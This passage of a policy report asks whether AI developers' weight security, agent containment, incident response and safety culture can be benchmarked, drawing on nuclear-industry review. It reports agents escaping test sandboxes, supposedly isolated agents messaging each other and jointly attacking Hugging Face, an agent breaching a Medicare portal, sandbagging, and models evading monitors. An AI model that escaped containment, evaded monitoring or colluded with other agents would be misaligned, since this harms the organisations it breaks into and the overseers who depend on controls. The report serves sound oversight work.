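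The know-how behind a model is also worth stealing, not just its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this know-how and finds 44 kinds of attack. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it is not yet a set of criteria. But it identifies a problem with peer review. Engineers from rival companies would be a serious leak risk if they spent two weeks walking around a developer's offices, as INPO's teams do at a power plant. A review body may therefore need permanent staff to review security, even if it borrows people from the industry for other subjects.

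### What a reviewer can test directly

Developers say much more about their security than outsiders can confirm. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Customers can usually read a SOC 2 report if they sign a confidentiality agreement, but the public cannot. *Security*, a talk on data-centre and weight security published by the research group FAR.AI, gives only the speaker's personal estimate because the information is not public. Developers have good reason to keep the details from attackers. INPO's confidential reports show that outsiders can review a company without publishing their findings, although the public then has to trust the reviewers.

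A reviewer with access to a developer's systems could test a good deal without relying on the developer's word:

| Requirement | A direct test | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff can reach the weights | Compare every account that has access with the current staff list | Whether an approved person would sell a copy |
| Nobody can copy the weights alone | Have one authorised engineer try it with a dummy file | Whether two people might work together |
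| Unusual transfers raise an alarm | Move a dummy file and time the response | Whether the alarm would catch a more patient thief |
| Staff repair known flaws quickly | Pick a set of published flaws and time each repair | Flaws that nobody has published |
| Hardware comes from trusted suppliers | Trace a sample of machines through the purchase records | Whether a state tampered with a part |

INPO's index-card exercise would work here too. Reviewers could note 50 weaknesses in one part of the network and ask the security team which it already knew about.

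Reviewers should check complete records where they can, because samples are weak evidence when a single failure matters. Suppose a reviewer picks 30 former employees at random from a long list of leavers and finds that all 30 have lost their access. The highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Nearly one in ten of all leavers could still have a working account. A nuclear inspector often has to accept this kind of uncertainty because a person has to check each valve, but a security reviewer can have a computer compare the full list of leavers with the full list of working accounts.

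The levels are also unstable, because they depend on what attackers can do, and AI is making attackers more capable. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An amateur may in time be able to afford an attack that once took a skilled team, and a developer could then drop a level on RAND's scale even if its security stayed the same.

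Zero Energy was easier to break into than a real company in important ways. No human defenders were watching, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection and the models' own safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

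The NCSC's advice afterwards suggests that the basic controls will last even as attackers improve. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to take unneeded systems off the internet, protect administrators' accounts, watch for suspicious activity and practise their response to incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he acknowledged none of this was new. But it had become more urgent, and he wanted organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A criterion such as "staff repair known flaws before attackers are likely to use them" could therefore keep the same wording for years while reviewers shortened the deadline.

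### Containment after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real organisations during tests. Over the following months, AISI and OpenAI described how they had changed their own practice, and the Australian government published guidance for others.

**AISI** took a calculated risk in the tests that led to its incident. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. It then paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and test environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. AISI calls this the first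 phase of the work.

**OpenAI** needed more than one attempt to secure its research environments. In August, it reported that it had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened those environments, tested them against attack and widened its monitoring. Classifiers now check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can escalate it to staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, a research model nevertheless gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused again. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of the rebuilt environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier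 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) groups safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When its own staff start to use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse by customers. A Japanese report on the plan, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that OpenAI trains models offline and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

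Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November), is for any organisation that tests AI models' hacking skills, especially when the models' safeguards are reduced. It does not cover agents in everyday use.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Tighter control of internet access | No internet during training | Work out how an agent could misuse its access, and limit permissions |
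| Monitoring | Live, during each test | Automated, with escalation to staff | Monitoring and human oversight |
| Stopping an agent | Not a separate commitment | Automatic on contact with the internet, and within 35 seconds of an order | Test emergency shutdown, and be able to isolate systems |
| Checking the design | Reassess tests and their environments | Have AI agents search for ways out | Model the threats first, and learn from incidents |

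All three limit what an agent can reach, monitor it while it runs and revisit the design of the environment. OpenAI and Australia also want a working shutdown procedure. Australia adds that an agent's passwords and keys should be short-lived and easy to revoke.

OpenAI and Australia differ most in how much they rely on the model to behave well. OpenAI counts alignment as one of its layers, while Australia warns against relying solely on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. The two positions are compatible as long as OpenAI's other layers would be enough without alignment, and a reviewer could ask for evidence that they would be. Anyone who tests a model's most dangerous abilities has to assume it will behave badly, because such tests often require turning its safeguards off.

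Realism is harder to reconcile with containment. An agent without internet access is safer to test, but it may do worse than a real attacker with the same model, so the developer might underestimate the danger. AISI can partly avoid this by simulating a whole network, as it did for Zero Energy. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. A strict containment criterion could therefore make a developer's capability tests less realistic, so the same reviewers should probably assess both.

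### Testing the whole chain

Containment does offer reviewers some numbers, but these need careful interpretation because the 35 seconds in OpenAI's plan start only when somebody gives the order. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedures that OpenAI announced in August. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm before they must pause the work. Together these limits allow up to an hour before the order, about 100 times as long as the shutdown. The automatic stop in the November plan removes this delay when the monitor detects contact with the internet, but the response to other kinds of misbehaviour may still have to wait for a person.

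A reviewer should therefore time the whole chain. With the developer's agreement, the review team could plant a harmless forbidden action in a test run, without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long the agent keeps working afterwards. Two teams that ran the same drill should get similar results, and those results would distinguish slow developers from fast ones. The drill would also show whether the monitoring works at all. Some of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes down, but research at Anthropic and elsewhere, cited by Fortune, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is doing. AISI has begun to attack frontier developers' internal monitors to find out what they miss, which is the nearest thing so far to outside verification of containment. It published early lessons from this work in July.

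Configuration is just as important. The Irregular test, OpenAI's September incident and the head start in Zero Energy all involved an environment that was not set up as its operators believed. A reviewer can check for this by running an ordinary program inside the sandbox and recording everything it can connect to. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every test should also record its configuration, so that an evaluator who finds a mistake months later can tell which tests it affected. This summer, Anthropic was able to search more than 141,000 past test runs and found three in which a model had reached real systems. A developer without such records would have found none and might have looked safer as a result.

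### Could a containment criterion outlast one model?

A criterion that specified a particular sandbox would probably not last. Zero Energy tests whether a model can break into a network rather than out of a sandbox, but both depend on finding weaknesses that nobody planted. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, and the next major model always did. Anyone who had certified that network as secure because Sol failed would have been wrong within months. AISI published the first benchmark of agents' ability to escape sandboxes only in March 2026, so there is also no long record for predicting how quickly that skill will grow.

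A criterion that specified a procedure could last much longer. It might require that, before using a new model for high-risk work, a developer have its most capable available model search for ways out of the environment while staff watch. The developer would then repair any faults found and repeat the search. The test would get harder as models improved. OpenAI did roughly this in September and found real faults.

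This procedure may miss escape routes, however, because the new model may be better at finding them than any model the developer can use to test the environment. Testing with the new model itself means putting it in an environment that nobody has yet shown can contain it. Developers can reduce that risk by starting the new model offline, without valuable credentials, and loosening the limits gradually. But they can't rule out sandbagging. AISI reported in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name despite AISI's initial countermeasures, so a model may well know who is testing it. After its own search, OpenAI concluded only that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, so a more difficult route might still exist.

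Weight security is **settled** for the ordinary controls that a reviewer can test directly, such as access lists, two-person approval, repair times and alarms. Security professionals agree on what these controls are, two reviewers who examine the same records should reach the same finding, and the controls have outlasted many generations of technology. They block known routes to theft, and timed tests would distinguish careful developers from careless ones better than certificates do. A claim to meet a whole RAND security level is only **provisional**, because it depends on a judgement about attackers whose abilities are changing, and SL5 is still a plan. None of this applies to a model whose developer publishes the weights.

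Containment practice is provisional too. The main requirements are recognisable and the arguments for them are simple, but in October AISI was still setting out how it would work with industry to develop best practice for frontier developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) presents its guidelines as early and expected to change, even though they would require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Reviewers could run drills and write findings about a shutdown that fails or a sandbox that is online by mistake. They should not yet grade developers on how secure their sandboxes are, because the next model might reverse the ranking.

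## Is incident response settled enough to benchmark?

When an agent escapes its test environment, incident response covers noticing the escape, stopping the agent, finding out what it did, telling the people it affected and keeping it from happening again. Nuclear operators have worked together to prevent repeat incidents for more than four decades, and their system is an example of mature practice.

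### How nuclear operators learn from an event

In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and the crew closed off the leak in time. Nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island, who later made much the same mistake.

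In 1980 the industry set up a programme, later run by INPO, to pass on such warnings. Plants must report many events to the NRC by law, and INPO's staff screen those reports along with others from suppliers and foreign operators. Most describe minor faults. The staff pick out events that one more failure could have made serious, or that could easily happen elsewhere, and analyse the causes with the plant concerned. INPO then sends the lessons to every member, the most important as Significant Operating Experience Reports. Each plant works out how the recommendations apply to it, and INPO's next evaluation team checks what the plant did about them.

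That final check was the one item Polich found on every evaluation plan. Without it, INPO would know only that it had sent the warning. The system also depends on plants reporting their failures, which Salem had partly stopped doing before its reactor failed to shut down automatically in 1983.

### What the field had agreed by May 2026

On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written by two NIST staff members, proposed two categories of incident: attacks on an AI system, such as stealing the model or corrupting its training data, and harm caused by an AI system's use or malfunction. The paper left open whether existing guidance was sufficient for either.

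Other speakers divided the subject differently. Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, separated accidents, security incidents and misuse. He then pointed out that misuse becomes a security incident if the developer intended the model to refuse the request. He listed common data fields and "naming things" among the work still to do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also draws a distinction useful for writing criteria, between continuously exchanging safety knowledge, formally notifying an authority after an incident, and containing and repairing the damage. It warns against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the capacity to respond. A developer could meet every reporting deadline and still be slow to stop an agent. The Forum runs a channel for its members to share vulnerabilities,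 threats and worrying capabilities, but it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

Other work from the same period also suggests that incident response is not settled. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a meeting of experts in Athens, found that definitions of AI incidents were "inconsistent and unclear" and that response capacity existed "on paper only". Gruetzemacher (2026) observed that very little research covers what to do once a system is operating outside human control. Japan AISI, a counterpart of the UK institute, published a guide to AI incident response but stated that the guide was not a list of best practices.

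Incident response is much more established in ordinary computer security. NIST first published guidance on it in 1991 and revised or replaced that guidance in 2004, 2012 and 2025, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But in its report on the workshop, announced on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives two of the reasons. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can act through several online services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently to similar conditions.

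### The ten practices

Five months after the workshop, on 16 October, three US agencies published the first detailed government guidance on incidents that agents cause. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a voluntary document for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (NSA is the National Security Agency and CISA the civilian cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's term for AI.)

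The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

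An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If someone hides a malicious instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies do not treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. This limits the category to cases where the agent itself departed from its task. Investigators may not know which kind of case they have until they read the logs, so a developer needs the same first response to both.

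The practices fall into five stages, which the National Law Review sets out in full.

To **prepare**, developers limit each agent's access to what its task requires, restrict communication between agents, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They are to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They also run drills, bring in outside auditors, give outsiders a way to report problems, and assess the risks before a training run or evaluation. Senior leaders must find the risk acceptable before work starts or resumes.

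To **detect** an incident, developers monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, and keep agents away from the monitoring logs. They can plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. They should also test their own monitors for weaknesses by attacking them. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems as monitors, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the volume of data had led developers to rely on them almost entirely (Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). On this point the agencies are asking developers to change what they do, so the guidance can't simply be a record of existing practice.

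When an agent breaks its limits, developers automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and cancel any passwords or keys the agent used. They preserve the weights, intermediate versions of the model, and logs that include the actions their controls rejected. People verify the key facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, since a closely related model might share the faults of the one under investigation.

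Developers recover by rebuilding from verified copies and testing every safeguard before they restart. They replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, then record the risk they have accepted. If the incident happened during training, the recovery procedure must not reinforce the misbehaviour or make it harder to detect. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a procedure hasn't made misbehaviour harder to detect.

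Finally, developers **report** the incident to everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach its target. They meet their legal duties and are then asked to share incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST's AI centre and the NSA. Where appropriate, they tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

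Most of this advice comes from ordinary computer security, where limited access, drills, preserved logs and cancelled passwords are routine. The advice on canaries for agents, cross-checking between model families and recovery during training is newer. ExecutiveGov reports that the newer advice draws on the AI centre's testing and on feedback from an industry task group.

Compared with INPO's programme, the practices give detailed guidance on how one company should handle an event but little on how other companies should learn from it. They call for developers to share lessons with partners and government, but do not make anyone responsible for screening the reports, writing recommendations for the whole industry and checking that each developer has acted. NIST plans a group in which organisations would exchange lessons and an update to its general guidance, but the plan has no deadlines,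 according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member federal board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board would supply the analysis but would not be a regulator, so somebody else would probably have to make sure that developers followed its advice.

### Two incidents, with hindsight

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI could not have been following the ten practices, which did not exist yet, but the incidents still show what a reviewer using the practices would have found.

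| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | June, probably about the 18th |
| Discovery by OpenAI | 20 July | August |
| Notification | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | 10 September, by email to a general address |
| First publication | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Fuller account | 26 August, by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | 10 November, when the government published its review's recommendations |

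The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. For Medicare, Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, gives the months of access and discovery and the date of the email. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) gives the date of the prime minister's announcement. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the notification 84 days after the breach, which would put the breach on 18 June if the notification it refers to is the email.

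In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not meet the practice on detection, because the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. This also delayed the shutdown, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents only after identifying them. A control meant to prevent agents from communicating with each other had also failed. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

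OpenAI did better afterwards, publishing a technical report 37 days after the discovery and letting two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish their own. This comes close to the practice on public sharing, which favours an independent investigation. Critics quoted by Johnson question why developers turn to a few small research organisations for this work when established incident-response firms exist. A review body could ask for both kinds of expertise, because a firm good at tracing intruders may know little about why a model acted as it did.

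In the **Medicare** breach, OpenAI again failed to meet the practice on detection, this time by at least six weeks. It met the practice on evidence, but late, by checking for misaligned activity by its models, which is how it found the breach. Its notification was poor. The email went to a general government address and took several more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, adds that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally informed. Altman acknowledged a problem with protocols.

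The harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal data, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*. But neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew that in June.

The delay between discovery and notification was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI made the discovery. A reviewer would probably consider 40 days too slow but might accept 10. The ten practices set no deadline for notifying a victim, so they do not establish how long a delay is acceptable.

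OpenAI was not the only developer to detect incidents slowly. TechRadar's article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July went unnoticed for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The writer co-founded a security company and has a commercial interest in better monitoring. Even so, he fairly criticises the practices for addressing the companies that run the agents, when about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached other organisations. Those organisations have their own logs, which the agent did not write and may not have been able to alter. A developer that reconstructs an incident only from its own records might miss part of it.

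### What the law requires developers to report

Australia's experience has made incident reporting a political priority there, but the existing laws do not agree on what an incident is:

| | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
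| EU Code of Practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the type |
| Australia's plan | Not yet defined | "Rapidly" |
| The ten US practices | Control incidents and near misses | None, and sharing is voluntary |

The Medicare breach fits the US definition of a control incident fairly well. SB 53 probably would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the agent posed no obvious catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, the answer would depend on whether the breach was serious. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger candidate for reporting under the Code's heading for cybersecurity breaches, but under SB 53 the answer would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much that raised the risk of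 a catastrophe. Careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether these incidents had to be reported.

The differences are partly deliberate. A law with penalties needs a fairly high reporting threshold, or companies would send the authorities too many trivial reports, while a system for learning needs a low one because near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. A review body for AI should therefore not take its definition of an incident from SB 53, even though every large developer in California already has to apply it.

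Ordinary cybersecurity law leaves another gap because it mostly places duties on the target of an attack. The US law CIRCIA, for example, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule to bring it into force was still awaiting White House review in November. In a control incident, the developer is the source, and its own systems may be working normally while its agent is inside someone else's.

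All the fixed deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a deadline of only 24 hours for notifying the government, also counted from discovery. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email would have missed a 15-day deadline if OpenAI had discovered the breach before 26 August. No such deadline would have covered the weeks before discovery, which were probably the longer part of the delay. A developer that rarely searches its logs will discover fewer incidents and so face fewer deadlines. Reviewers should therefore measure the time from event to discovery separately, and check how thoroughly the developer looks for incidents.

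The Frontier Model Forum warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. The EU Code largely avoids this problem by asking for a brief initial report and fuller ones later. The victim of an attack also needs to know quickly that it is happening, but can wait to learn why.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. One is to consider making it mandatory to report misaligned behaviour, and cyber incidents involving agents, within a time limit. The review itself creates no duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government separately announced that it would legislate six obligations for frontier AI companies: to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents, publish safety frameworks, and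 adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce them.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the government still has to define, including which companies the law covers, what counts as a notifiable incident, how fast "rapidly" is and how large the penalties are. The review also recommended exploring limits on how the authorities may use what companies disclose in their reports. Such limits would matter because officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent a model from causing harm, and a company that fears prosecution has a reason to describe an incident as vaguely as the law allows.

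American lawyers have noticed the same tension. The National Law Review article advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations, so that the reports stay protected in court. This is sensible for a company that expects a lawsuit, but INPO's method depends on sharing the causes of an event with every other operator. Confidentiality within a review body might allow both legal protection and sharing, if courts respected it. It would not help if staff hid incidents from their own managers, which is a question of safety culture.

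### Can a reviewer use practices this new?

By early December the ten practices were seven weeks old, and no developer had a record of results under them. This matters less for the parts that come from computer security, where people have tested the same ideas in many incidents, than for the new parts. Nobody knows how often canaries catch a capable agent, or whether recovery during training makes a model safer or only better at hiding unsafe behavior.

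The definitions are the main obstacle to grading. The agencies tell developers to set up a scoring system for the severity of incidents but leave a common one to future work, so each company will decide what is "significant", which could change any count enormously. Fladgate's round-up cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. Even 20,000 would be more than 600 times the roughly 30 that four developers had disclosed by October. Most were probably minor, but a ranking by number of incidents would mainly reflect what each company chose to count.

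A review body could test the definitions fairly easily. It could take 100 logged events from several developers, remove the names, and ask two teams to sort them separately into control incidents, near misses and neither. If the teams mostly agreed, the terms would be ready to use in criteria. If they didn't, the review body could use the disputed cases to find which words needed tightening. INPO and the NRC had to do something similar in 1984 because they had been counting scrams differently.

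Until then, the definition of a near miss is contested as a basis for grading. Incident response as a whole is **provisional**. Its five stages are recognisable and will probably outlast several generations of models, but the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details.

Preserving evidence is closer to settled, because a reviewer can choose a past run and ask the developer to reconstruct what the agent did. So is the duty to tell a victim, which hardly anyone disputes. A reviewer could check that the developer keeps a current list of emergency contacts, and could run a drill to see how long a warning takes to reach a person who can act on it. OpenAI would have failed that drill with its email to Australia. Automatic shutdowns also need regular drills. According to Fladgate, an automatic shutdown failed during an incident on 20 September, and the model ran for more than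 two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

The most useful criterion might be how a developer has responded to incidents elsewhere, which INPO put on every evaluation plan. Reviewers could take a published incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and ask every other developer whether it had checked if its own agents could communicate when they should be isolated, whether it had searched its old logs, and what it had changed. This would not require a common severity scale or a theory of how models behave, and a developer that had only read the report would have little evidence to offer. However, somebody would first have to turn the published accounts into specific recommendations, and so far no organisation has that job.

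## Can an AI developer's safety culture be benchmarked?

An organisation's safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how it weighs safety against its other goals. At an AI developer, it influences whether an engineer reports an agent that has exceeded its limits, and whether the manager who reads the report is willing to delay a release. The nuclear industry has written down what a good safety culture looks like, but only after two decades of reviewing more tangible things.

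### How the nuclear industry made culture reviewable

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. Staff had seen signs of a leak for years. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner persuaded it to let the reactor run until mid-February.

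INPO published its "Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture" in November 2004, more than 24 years after its first pilot evaluation. The eight principles, which the NRC lists beside its own terms, include "Trust permeates the organization" and "A questioning attitude is cultivated". Research on safety culture was still at an early stage. In a May 2004 report, *USA Optimal Culture*, the Utilities Services Alliance, a group of plant operators, set out to establish whether culture affects performance and whether anyone could assess it accurately.

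Principles this broad give a reviewer little to look for. INPO's 2009 supplement, *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture Addendum I*, added behaviours and actions that support them. By then INPO and the NRC were describing culture in different vocabularies, which confused the plants. The NRC held four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013 to agree on common terms with the industry. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) came out of the same effort, and WANO issued the traits as its own principles five months later. There are ten, with 40 more specific attributes beneath them:

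| Trait | In brief |
|---|---|
| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety |
| Questioning attitude | People challenge assumptions and stop when conditions are uncertain |
| Safety communication | People speak candidly to managers, colleagues and regulators |
| Leadership accountability | Leaders' decisions, budgets and rewards put safety first |
| Decision-making | People establish that an action is safe before they proceed |
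| Respectful work environment | Managers encourage differing opinions and resolve them fairly |
| Continuous learning | The organisation learns from events, self-assessment and other companies |
| Problem identification and resolution | Staff report even small problems, and managers fix them |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can raise concerns without retaliation, including through a channel outside their line of management |
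| Work processes | People plan their work, keep equipment within its design margins and follow procedures |

To look for the traits, reviewers survey staff on how far they agree with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". In interviews, they can ask a mechanic and a manager the same question and compare the answers. They also watch people work, as Polich saw at Point Beach, which shows whether a supervisor corrects a shortcut or ignores it.

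NRC inspectors assess safety culture through their ordinary findings. When a worker does a job without an approved work order, for example, the inspector can record the breach and label its main cause, such as weak control of work. Under the NRC's 2011 rules, four or more findings with the same label within 12 months counted as a theme, and the NRC then considered whether the plant was doing enough to address it. An AI review body could copy this method with little extra work. If reviewers found four cases in a year where operators wrongly believed a test environment was offline, they would have good grounds for a finding about unchecked assumptions.

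The NRC's 2011 policy statement described nine traits of a good safety culture but was not a regulation, according to The Day's *NRC issues safety culture policy*. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the NRC for declaring such cultures "swell" without requiring them. His complaint is fair if culture matters as much as the NRC believes. But an inspector must prove a violation to fine a company, and it is hard to prove that managers don't welcome bad news. A peer reviewer can raise the problem with the chief executive without having to prove it in court.

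### Does measured culture track performance?

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) provides the best evidence from US nuclear plants. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO, which owned the survey data. In the summer of 2010, the survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded. The 2,876 usable responses came from 63 sites, or 97% of those operating.

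The survey began with 110 statements, which staff rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Morrow and colleagues cut these to 60 and grouped them under nine factors, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and training quality. They then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems:

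| Measure | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Impurities in plant water and steam systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Injuries at work | 0.01* | −0.25* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant. The overall culture score correlated significantly with six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, with coefficients from −0.26 to −0.45. These correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that the culture score statistically accounts for roughly 7% to 20% of the variation between sites. The estimates are also imprecise. With 63 sites, the 95% confidence interval around −0.37 runs from about −0.57 to −0.13.

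The study cannot show that better culture caused better performance. Some of the 2010 scrams happened before staff filled in the survey, so those shutdowns may have lowered their opinion of the plant. Old equipment or a shortage of money could cause both shutdowns and low morale, and would still be there the following year. Some of the performance measures also count findings that NRC inspectors attributed to human or organisational weaknesses, so they partly reflect the inspectors' own view of the culture. Morrow and colleagues draw no causal conclusion and point out that nobody has established a score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

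A survey can still be a useful warning sign, even if a low score is not itself the underlying problem. The "questioning attitude" factor was a particularly good indicator. Sites that scored low on it tended to have more staff taking safety concerns to the NRC in both years (correlations of −0.41 and −0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that these staff may have lost confidence in their plant's own ways of dealing with problems.

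Anyone who repeated the study at AI developers would have to survey plenty of people. The published statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers lay between sites, while the rest lay between colleagues at the same site. If ρ is the share between sites, the reliability of an average over n people is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.056, the reliability of a site's average score is about 0.73 for 46 people, the study's average per site. It would be 0.54 for 20 people and 0.86 for 100. A reviewer who talked to 20 engineers at each of two developers could easily rank their cultures in the wrong order.

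The small number of developers is a harder problem. With five companies, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, roughly twice the largest overall figure in the nuclear study. Comparing companies would therefore not show whether culture scores predict anything in AI.

### What outsiders can see at AI developers

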